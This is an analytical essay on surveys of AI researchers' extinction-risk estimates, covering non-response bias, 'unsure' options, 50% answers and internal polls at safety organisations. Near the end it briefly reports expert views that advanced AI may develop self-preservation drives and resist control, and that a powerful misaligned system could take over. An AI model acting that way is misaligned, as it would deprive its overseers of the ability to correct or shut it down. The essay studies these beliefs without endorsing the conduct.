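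At the lower limit, about 760 published AI researchers gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, whatever we assume about the others. That is enough to support Grace's argument that people are wrong to think nobody in the field is worried, but a claim about half of AI researchers needs evidence about the other nine-tenths.

### Evidence about the people who stayed away

Neither end of the range is believable. The true share could be 5% only if every non-respondent put the risk below 10%, including those who were on holiday or never saw the email. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised a more moderate objection. The reader suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did.

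Grace replies in the FAQ that if the subject put many people off, more of them should have left when they reached the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. This is reassuring, but it isn't very strong evidence about people who never started. A respondent who reaches the last extinction question after a quarter of an hour, expecting $50, has a good reason to finish that someone deciding whether to open an email doesn't have, whatever either thinks of the subject.

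The team also directly compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using what it could find about them in public sources. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

These gaps affect the results only if the under-represented groups hold different views. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of each sample. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the result. Citations made hardly any difference, as 59.0% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 5% or more, against 57.8% of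 all respondents. Experience made more difference. Among people with at least 20 years in their field the share was 48.0%, so that group's median was below 5%. AI Impacts' conclusion that seniority had little effect is fair for citations but a bit too strong for experience.

Comparing respondents and nonrespondents using public records can't detect differences in attitude among researchers with similar records. Two professors with the same employer, age and citation count look identical, even if one answered because the subject fascinates her and the other deleted the email because he finds it silly.

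The most useful evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little", for people who had come across the topic in a few conversations. Among respondents who chose either answer, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of all respondents answered "a great deal". People don't usually join a survey to promote a cause they have barely thought about, so committed campaigners can't be responsible for the 5%.

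This doesn't rule out a milder effect. Among researchers with no particular interest in the subject, those who find it plausible that machines could surpass humans may be somewhat more likely to answer an email about the future of AI. The subgroup also can't represent people who have thought hard about extinction and dismissed the risk.

The calculations below show how large such an effect would have to be to bring the median below 5%. They start from the 57.8% of respondents in 2023 who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median stays at 5% or above as long as this share is at least half.

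| Assumption | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Non-respondents would answer just as respondents did | 58% |
| Everyone who had thought "a great deal" about the subject gave at least 5%, and the analysis leaves them all out | 53% |
| Non-respondents are 10 percentage points less likely than respondents to give at least 5% | 49% |
| Non-respondents are half as likely as respondents to give at least 5% | 33% |

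Grace is right that an excess of highly concerned researchers would not bring the median below 5%, but a modest difference across the whole population would. It is therefore uncertain that the typical researcher gives at least 5%, though a large minority does even under the last assumption.

Another survey gives some reason to take the modest difference seriously. Grace and colleagues report that in 2019 a team led by Baobao Zhang asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same five outcomes. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (about 20%) replied, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The ESPAI median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The gap between the two surveys could come from the timing or some detail of the questionnaire, but it shows that a similar population can produce a median below 5%.

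Comparisons over time are fragile in the same way. Across the three extinction questions, the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% works out at about 47% in 2023 and 51% in the next round. Although that rise was small, the general question's median doubled from 5% to 10%. The response rate also fell by about a third, and a slight change in who replied could have been enough to double the median.

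To learn more, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If a larger payment doubled the response rate in a randomly chosen group and the answers stayed the same, reluctant researchers would probably resemble willing ones. AI Impacts could also compare early replies with late ones, since someone who replies to a fourth reminder is presumably more like a non-respondent than someone who replies the same day. Grace says that in 2022, 8–9% of recipients responded to the first invitations and reminders raised this to about 17%, so roughly half the respondents replied only after a reminder.

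### A researcher who declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. Many of them, he said, came from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions but wanted a careful analysis of each risk, not a survey about how much to worry.

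His objection to the assumption is valid for the question about five long-run outcomes, which contains it. Respondents could not skip that question, so anyone who thought the assumption absurd had to answer anyway or leave the survey. But the three extinction questions do not contain the assumption, so someone who believes that machines will never match people can answer 0%. The questions about dates also allowed for this view, and the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years.

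Grace replied to Scientific American that at least one survey should ask AI researchers about extinction, though not at the expense of every other subject. In the FAQ she adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction, which partly answers the charge that the questions were slanted. The other half were asked about extinction first, and AI Impacts could compare the two groups' answers to see whether the order mattered.

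The refusal shows that some people stay away because of their opinions, but not how many. Few of those who started left over the question with the assumption, since only 74 of the 2,778 respondents failed to answer it. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and answered nothing. If all of them would have given "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, adding them to the respondents would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. This is an extreme case, because many of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up.

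In the 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they did not want to take part, and twelve did. Two mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as calls to slow down AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Grace thinks it unlikely that even a tenth of non-respondents had such motives. Her estimate rests on very little evidence, but a tenth would have a limited effect. If they would all have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled respondents, the 2023 share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%.

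People who disapprove of a survey sometimes answer it anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Mitchell ignored her invitation simply because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on extinction risk from AI. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents in order to reduce non-response bias. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing that bias and then introduce it deliberately. This is a reasonable defence of the recruitment, but it doesn't settle Dietterich's complaint, because honest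 organisers can still choose questions that reflect their own worries.

### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Even if all 20,000 authors replied, their answers would be only as good as their ability to judge the risk. To estimate the chance of extinction from AI, a person has to judge how capable AI systems will become, whether developers can make them pursue the intended aims, how companies and governments will behave, and whether a hostile system or its users could overcome all human resistance. Publishing in machine learning helps most with the first question and somewhat with the second. The other two depend more on knowledge of politics, security and biology, and no profession covers all four.

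Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt their respondents' forecasting skill and write that these researchers may know too little about the non-technical factors. They also take the wide disagreement among respondents as a sign of inaccuracy, because when answers differ so much, most must be far from the truth. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, since these researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and respondents did not have to justify their numbers. He is very likely right about those who can't remember thinking about the subject.

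The XPT shows how much the choice of expert can matter. Its organisers asked several groups for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

| Group in the XPT | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

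The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', so an organiser could change the headline considerably by choosing whom to invite. The intervals are wide because the groups were small; the general existential risk experts numbered only 15. The figures also don't show who is right. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but that accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Specialists know more about their subject, but many chose it because they already thought the danger was serious.

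The ESPAI may also be losing some of the people who know most about the newest systems. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Researchers whose employers keep their work secret never get on the list. In 2023, the industry researchers on the list were less likely to reply than the academics.

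Including more company researchers might raise the estimates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. But someone can expect explosive growth without expecting extinction, and 25 interviews can't show how company researchers as a whole would answer. Their jobs might also influence their answers in either direction, since they see unreleased systems but depend on the industry for income.

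Selection can also happen long before a survey begins. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Students who think advanced AI is impossible, or too dangerous to build, may choose another subject. The absence of these two groups could push the estimates in opposite directions, and a higher response rate would not correct for it, because people who never enter the field are not in the population being surveyed.

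## What an unsure option does to the answers

The ESPAI's extinction question asks for a percentage. A researcher who has never thought about extinction risk can skip the question, but the form has no "unsure" option. Nearly all respondents in 2023 wrote a number, but we can't tell from this whether they had one in mind before they read the question.

Many polls on other subjects include an answer such as "unsure", "don't know" or "no opinion". Survey researchers have studied these options for decades, mostly with questions about politics, and still disagree about whether to offer them. People without a view can choose such an answer instead of making one up, but people who have a view can also choose it to avoid working out what they think.

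### Four reasons for answering "unsure"

| Reason | What the person might say about extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| No view | "I've never thought about it." |
| A view with a wide range | "Somewhere between 1% and 30%." |
| The question seems ill-posed | "It depends what you count as disempowerment." |
| Unwillingness to say | "I have a number, but I don't want to see it quoted." |

An analyst who needs a number from everybody would be wrong to record all four people as 50%, the middle of the scale. The person with the wide range has ruled out 50%. The one who finds the question ill-posed can't give a probability until somebody specifies the event, and the one who won't say may privately think 2% or 80%.

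The person with no view is a harder case, because 50% can seem the natural way to express ignorance. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* gives the example of a coin toss. Before the toss, people happily say the chance of heads is 50–50. After the toss, with the coin still covered, they say it again more grudgingly, although the result is now fixed and they just don't know it.

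Someone who knows nothing else about a coin can reasonably give heads a 50% chance because the two sides are alike, but extinction and survival are not alike in that way. Suppose a respondent with no view reasons that AI will either cause human extinction or not, and gives each possibility 50%. If the form had instead listed extinction from AI this century, extinction from AI later, and no extinction from AI, the same reasoning would lead her to give each a third. Her total probability of extinction from AI would rise from 50% to 67%, though she had learned nothing new.

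Unlike someone with no opinion, someone who has weighed the evidence and concluded that the chance is about even can write 50%. On agree-or-disagree questions, the equivalent is being torn between the two sides. Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, compared people who were torn with people who had no opinion, using seven policy questions from a panel of American voters in the late 1950s. People who hadn't finished high school were on average 3.6 times as likely as college-educated people to have no opinion, but only about 0.8 times as likely to choose the middle answer, "not sure, it depends". A single "unsure" option would have hidden this difference. Smith considered whether the two groups merely answered in different styles, but thought the difference was real.

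Even people who work with probabilities every day are often unwilling to say how much they know. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff notes that some weather forecasters would still rather say less about this. He considers experts' reluctance understandable and thinks identifying its causes could make their advice more useful. In the Svenska Dagbladet poll, the researchers who said far too little is known may have been similarly reluctant, or they may have had a very wide range of probabilities in mind, and their reply alone doesn't show which.

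### Opinions about laws nobody had heard of

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many answers to opinion polls do not reflect an opinion. He used data from a panel of voters who had answered identical questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Sturgis and Smith (2010) recount in *Fictitious issues revisited*, some people's answers on some issues were so unstable that one year's answer did not help predict the next. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. He thought people were in effect answering at random, to keep the interview going and to avoid looking ignorant.

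Pierce and Rose (1974), however, reanalysed the panel in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. They argued that a person's answers can vary over time even if she has an attitude. For example, a voter who only slightly favours a policy might support it in one interview and oppose it in the next, depending on what she has just read.

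A more direct test is to ask people about something they can't have a view on. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed the Monetary Control Act and the Agricultural Trade Act, which were real proposals that hardly anyone could have known about. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. Sturgis and Smith report that around a third of respondents in each project gave an opinion.

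Both teams also tried a version with a filter, which explicitly let people say they had no opinion. Smith quotes the trade act filter, which added "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" to the usual question. With a filter, the share of people giving an opinion fell from about a third to about a tenth.

| Version of the question | Gave an opinion on the obscure or invented law |
|---|---|
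| Favour or oppose | about 33% |
| Favour, oppose or no opinion | about 10% |

Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that a much higher share of people, 70%, had answered a question about an imaginary Metallic Metals Act, but Schuman and Presser found the story to be apocryphal.

People did not seem to choose these answers at random. Schuman and Presser found that opinions on the obscure laws were related to people's confidence in the government, and some respondents' remarks showed that they had guessed what the law was about. Somebody who hears "monetary control" may think of tighter public spending and answer accordingly. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked randomly divided samples about three invented issues, then repeated the experiment. They attributed the answers largely to pressure from how interviewers asked the questions and handled people who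 said "don't know".

An AI researcher who has never considered extinction could answer in the same way. She might base her answer on how much she trusts technology companies, or on how wrong she thinks earlier warnings about technology have been. Pollsters could learn something about her from that answer, but little about the risk.

It is hard to say whether researchers are more or less prone to this than the public. In the American experiments, less educated people were more likely to offer an opinion on the invented laws when there was no filter. Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain about a fictitious Monetary Control Bill. They found that political knowledge made people less likely to answer, but a stated interest in politics made them more likely to. Interest had the stronger effect, particularly if the interviewer asked about it first. People who had just said they followed politics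 may have felt they ought to have an opinion. AI researchers know a lot about AI and are presumably interested in it, so they have some of both tendencies.

Respondents can also think about extinction from AI on the spot and reach a sensible first estimate, which they can't do for an imaginary law. Still, the experiments show that a high rate of answering is weak evidence that people already had a view. ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, but this adds little evidence, since people may write 5% simply to mean "unlikely".

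### Why people with a view also choose "unsure"

Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that filters remove real opinions as well as made-up ones. They attributed this to satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of making the effort to find the best one. A person may hold beliefs relevant to a question without ever having combined them into an opinion. Combining them takes effort, which the person can easily avoid by answering "don't know."

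*Estimating public opinion from surveys* describes the evidence, from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990. Offering "don't know" reduced the number of usable answers, and with it the statistical power to detect differences, but the remaining answers were no better in quality. If the option had screened out mostly made-up answers, quality should have risen. Krosnick's team also found that the option appealed most to people who put little effort into the interview, and that more people chose it late in the survey. The ESPAI puts its extinction question at the end, so an unsure option there might attract tired respondents as well as those who have no view.

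*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) says this became the conventional wisdom. It accepts that some people satisfice, particularly on certain issues, but calls for the question to be re-examined. The findings of Krosnick's team and those on invented laws are compatible. Most people have some basis for an opinion on a familiar public issue, so a filter loses real opinions, but they have none on an invented law, so there it loses only guesses. Extinction from AI probably lies in between, closer to the familiar issue for people who follow the debate.

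The wording of the filter also affects how many people give an opinion. In experiments reported in *'No Opinion'-Filters* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1989), a strongly worded filter led people to expect difficult questions that they might not know enough to answer, which discouraged them from giving general opinions they did hold. "Have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?" is therefore likely to exclude more people than a plain "no opinion" at the end of the list. Among AI researchers, a demanding filter might discourage careful people who know how little evidence there is, so that more of the remaining answers come from confident people who know less.

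### How 30% agreement becomes 60%

Suppose an organisation asks 100 researchers whether they agree that a certain approach to alignment will work for the most capable AI systems, and 30 agree, 20 disagree and 50 are unsure. The organisation could accurately report that 30% of the researchers agree, or that 60% of the 50 who gave an opinion agree. But a headline that shortens the second result to "60% of researchers agree" would wrongly present the 30 who agree as a majority of all 100.

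The shortened headline would be right only if the unsure researchers would have split in the same proportions as the rest. The organisation might try to find out by removing the unsure option and making everyone choose.

| What the 50 unsure researchers do when they have to choose | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 80% | 20% |
| Divide in the same proportions as the others | 60% | 40% |
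| Divide evenly | 55% | 45% |
| All disagree | 30% | 70% |

Without an unsure option, agreement could end up anywhere between 30% and 80%, and a majority would disagree if at least 31 of the 50 unsure researchers did. The experiments on invented laws suggest that people without a view would answer based on a related attitude. If the alignment approach comes from a company that many of the 50 distrust, most of them might disagree for that reason. A reader who saw only the final percentages would mistake that distrust for a judgement about alignment.

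Asking for probabilities has the same problem. Suppose those who agree put the chance of success at 90%, those who disagree put it at 10%, and the unsure researchers write 50% because they have to give a number. The median is then 50%, but without the unsure researchers it would be 90%, because 30 of the remaining 50 gave that answer. A reader could not tell from either median that half the group had no estimate.

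### When 50% means "no idea"

Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) concluded in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* that some people answer 50% to mean "fifty–fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea. They looked at surveys in which people had estimated the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found suspiciously many 50s. In two studies, the surplus appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale of explicit answers.

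People who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort a mean considerably. If 90 people give an average of 5% and another 10 write 50%, the mean is 9.5%, almost twice what it would be without those 10. The median would probably change little. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) warned that such answers are a problem for decision analysts and others who rely on probability judgements, and looked for a way to redistribute the excess 50% answers.

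The ESPAI's extinction question has a single answer box, the kind of format that produces the surplus of 50% answers. This effect could explain part of the gap in 2023 between the mean for extinction or disempowerment (nearly 17%) and the mean for all "extremely bad" outcomes (9%). Someone with no idea might write 50% in the single box but put 20% on each of the five long-run outcomes. If a tenth of respondents did this, they would add 5 percentage points to the first mean and 2 to the second, which would account for about 3 points of the nearly 8-point gap. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and AI researchers use probabilities more than most people do, so the real effect may be smaller.

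The surplus also weakens Grace's argument that answers as high as 50% make it unlikely that 5% means "almost zero". Some people who answered 50% may have meant that they had no idea. Answers of 10%, 20% or 30% are better evidence for her, since people don't use those numbers to mean "I don't know".

Letting people answer in words such as "unlikely" would probably make matters worse. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment that tested how well 1,202 people's understanding of a probability matched a standard scale when they read it in words, in numbers or in both. When they read numbers rather than words, people agreed better with the scale and distinguished low from high probabilities more clearly, and there was a smaller surplus of answers at 50. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

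### Answering with a range

If a poll accepts ranges, a respondent who thinks the risk is "somewhere between 1% and 30%" can say so instead of choosing an unsure option or a single number. The economist Charles Manski and his co-authors have tried this in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They asked people for their chance of developing dementia, then whether the figure was exact or stood for a range. Nearly half had a range in mind, although all of them had first given a single number.

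When researchers estimate extinction risk from AI as a range, an analyst can still calculate a group result, but it is also a range.

| Respondent | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A, who has an exact figure | 5% | 5% |
| B | 1% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 60% |
| Mean | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| Median | 5% | 20% |

If each person's credence is within their stated range, the group's mean must be between 5.3% and 28.3%, and its median between 5% and 20%. A fourth researcher who said only "unsure" could be included with a range of 0% to 100%. The mean would then be between 4% and 46%, a much wider range, because one missing answer matters a lot in a small group.

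If respondents can give a range, the analyst can tell someone who is confident of 5% from someone who would accept anything from 1% to 30% but would write 5% if allowed only one number. Ranges help less with people with no view, who may make up two numbers instead of one. Pollsters also have to explain what the ends of the range mean, because one respondent may give the lowest and highest figures she considers at all defensible, while another who is equally uncertain gives a narrow band around her best guess.

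### How much AI experts know about the arguments

A non-attitude is most likely when the subject is unfamiliar. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, checked how familiar AI experts were with the main ideas of AI safety. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

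| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation | 63% | 21% |
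| Coherent extrapolated volition | Aiming AI at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

In the paper's detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it or had heard the term. This contradicts the abstract, which states that only 21% had heard of it.

Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with parts of machine learning. About 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of how systems learn from data. Some of their unfamiliarity with safety concepts may therefore reflect specialisation. But instrumental convergence is central to the argument that AI systems might resist control, so respondents who don't know it may be judging extinction risk without having encountered one of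 the main arguments for it.

People can have a view about an idea without knowing its technical name. In Field's survey, 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about the concept, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with the claim while barely knowing the term. They may have worked it out for themselves, or agreed because it sounded plausible. A filter might have helped to distinguish these two groups.

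Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample included safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their answers would strengthen the correlation whatever its cause.

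Another part of the survey counts somewhat against Field's explanation. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely moved, whether they had read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a news article that didn't mention extinction. If they had made up their first answers on the spot, a persuasive passage should have changed more of them. But the evidence is thin, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, and some may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent.

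Field's statements had a neutral middle answer but no unsure option. This creates the same ambiguity as in the earlier example, where 30 researchers agreed. On whether some AI systems may have welfare that people should care about, 57% agreed, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral. Leaving out the neutral answers would raise agreement to 73%. Some neutral respondents may have been torn, while others may never have considered the matter.

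### Choosing a format

The best argument for requiring a number is that it makes people with some relevant knowledge use it. A vague feeling that the risk is small becomes a figure that organisers can compare with others and, for nearer events, check against the outcome. Experts do answer such questions, even about events without a close precedent. In 2005, when the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant called a meeting on avian flu, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked the participants for the probability that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years, defining efficient spread as at least two generations of human cases. A definition that precise gives respondents less reason to reject the question as ill-posed than the ESPAI's "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" does.

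The argument for allowing "unsure" is strongest when many respondents may know nothing about the subject. Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, proposes that opinion polls should include "don't know" unless pollsters can reasonably expect nearly everyone to have a view already. He thinks that is probably the less common situation. On Field's figures, more than half of AI experts had at most heard of scalable oversight, so a poll asking them about it would clearly need the option, though a poll of people who work on it would not.

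The choice also depends on what the organisers want to learn.

| Purpose | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Comparing a new round with earlier ones | The old format, without a new option |
| Finding out how many people have a considered view | A mildly worded "no opinion" option |
| Collecting forecasts from people who have studied the subject | A number from everyone, with an optional range |
| Finding out why people cannot or will not answer | Separate options for the different reasons |

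Adding an unsure option for every ESPAI respondent would make the next result hard to compare with previous ones. If the median rose, it could be because researchers had become more concerned, or because those who used to write 1% for lack of a better answer now chose "unsure" and no longer counted toward the median. AI Impacts could avoid this problem by giving the option to a random half of its sample and keeping the old form for the rest.

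Such an experiment would also let researchers estimate how the unsure respondents would answer if they had to give a number. Suppose that 50% of the people with the old form give extinction a chance of at least 10%. With the new form, 30% choose "unsure", and 55% of the remaining 70% give at least 10%, which is 38.5% of the whole group. Because the forms were assigned at random, the 11.5-point difference must come from the people who chose "unsure", provided that the option doesn't change what everyone else writes. About 38% of them (11.5 out of 30) would then have given at least 10% if the form had required a number.

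## Polls inside organisations and research communities

Companies, research teams and professional networks also poll their own people about AI risk, partly because colleagues can disagree for years without noticing. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, points out that many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

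A poll can also help a team choose what to work on. For example, if most members think governments could agree to delay dangerous systems, the team has a reason to work on such agreements. Some organisations publish their results to tell outsiders what their staff think. Conjecture (2023), a London AI safety company, took its questions from earlier public surveys so that readers could compare its staff's answers with other people's.

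### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed safety researchers at five organisations after a forum argument about what AI safety researchers believe. In that argument, he had quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at those organisations would give a certain kind of catastrophe more than a 10% chance.

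He invited about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. The number is approximate partly because a contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them qualified. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the research question, the cause was too little technical work on AI safety, and in the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. A note to the research question told respondents to compare our future with one in which civilisation had made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for the equivalent of 200 years. Bensinger asked both questions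 because someone might expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe even after an enormous research effort.

Respondents wrote in a probability for each question. The form had no unsure option, but many people used the comment box to say that their numbers were unstable. One person gave ranges instead, 10–50% and 10–90%.

| Respondents | Research question: mean | Median | Misalignment question: mean | Median |
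|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 who named MIRI | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 22 who named another organisation | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |

MIRI staff were far more pessimistic than the others, but there were only five of them. Without them, the mean for the misalignment question would fall from 40% to about 35%. The 17 people who named no organisation had a mean of 45%, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI.

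Bensinger published the answers in an anonymised spreadsheet and said he planned no analysis, but he did check his own prediction. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of his five organisations, 11 (58%) answered the research question with a probability above 10%, well short of the 80% he had predicted. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also thought his original claim now looked doubtful.

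### What readers expected

Bensinger described the survey publicly about six days before he released the results, so that readers could commit to predictions first. One reader, who kept a database of published risk estimates, made detailed predictions for the research question.

| Figure | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all answers | 14% | 30% |
| Median of all answers | 6% | 20% |
| Mean at MIRI | 40% | 70% |
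| Mean elsewhere | 7% | 19% |

Two others also guessed too low. One predicted a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the research question, though his own answer to it, 20%, matched the actual median. The other expected averages of around 20% for both questions. Three readers are too few to prove much, but they followed this debate closely and still underestimated how worried the respondents were. Bensinger, by contrast, had overestimated how many of his colleagues would give answers above 10%.

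A reader who had collected roughly 15 estimates was surprised that the results of Bensinger's survey were higher than most of them. He suspected that people lower their numbers when speaking publicly to avoid seeming strange. He had noticed himself doing this in two conversations, and had felt uneasy about giving his real, high probabilities in another survey even though he believed it was anonymous. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's, which he saw as a problem for this explanation.

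### A similar survey with lower answers

One of those three was by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. They asked 75 people for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The mean answer was 23% and the median was 10%. Their definition included deliberate misuse of AI, which Bensinger's misalignment question left out, so their figures should have been higher than his mean of 40% and median of 30%, but they were lower.

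The mix of respondents explains part of the gap. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the Carlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. But the other 22 in Bensinger's survey still had a median of 26%. Carlier and colleagues also wanted respondents who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk, and approached more small groups and fewer AI researchers than Bensinger did.

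The answer scale may also have affected the results. Carlier and colleagues offered a list of percentages beginning at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that respondents infer from such a list that low answers are normal.

His own survey may have pushed people the other way. He warned that respondents knew he considered the risk high, and that some might have wanted to agree with him or been influenced by the forum argument. They also could not count on being anonymous to him, since the data he received included names, which he removed before publishing. He checked whether MIRI staff had been especially keen to reply. They made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference too small to show much. An organisation could reduce this pressure on respondents by asking someone with no known position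 to send the invitations and collect the replies.

### A worried company and a worried summit

In April 2023, 23 people at Conjecture answered two questions, adapted from the ESPAI, about the probability of human extinction or disempowerment. For loss of control of AI, the median answer was 70% and the mean 59%. For AI in general, including misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody answered below 10%. One person rejected the premise, and the main complaint was that the questions had no deadline.

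These medians are in a consistent order, unlike the ESPAI's, probably because Conjecture's staff saw both questions together and could compare their answers. Conjecture's report says that one employee gave the general question a higher probability and had probably misread it, but a higher probability there is consistent. The author probably meant a lower one.

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the figures may include some risk from other causes.

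The organisers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves attention. This self-selection can greatly skew a poll's results. Suppose half of a field puts the risk at 5% and half at 40%, and people in the more worried half are four times as likely to attend a summit. Four-fifths of the attendees will then say 40%, and the attendees' mean estimate will be 33%, compared with 22.5% for the whole field.

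One critic described an "echo chamber" in which organisers invite people with similar views, ask them to read essays by prominent members, poll them, and then report that leaders in AI safety agree. He estimated that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays or seeing the full programme, and that the results showed a wide range of views. Another critic proposed checking whether the organisers had invited the best-known opponents of the majority view. That seems a useful test, because answers can vary widely even when whole schools of thought are missing.

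### Polls about alignment

Some groups poll their members on arguments about alignment, and the answers can affect the groups' work. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that advanced AI would lead to ruin. They used a scale from "agree" to "disagree", with "unclear" in the middle. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports broad agreement that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system could easily take over. Most respondents disagreed that survival requires the kind of plan Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. The group was divided on whether countries and companies could cooperate to avoid building dangerous AI.

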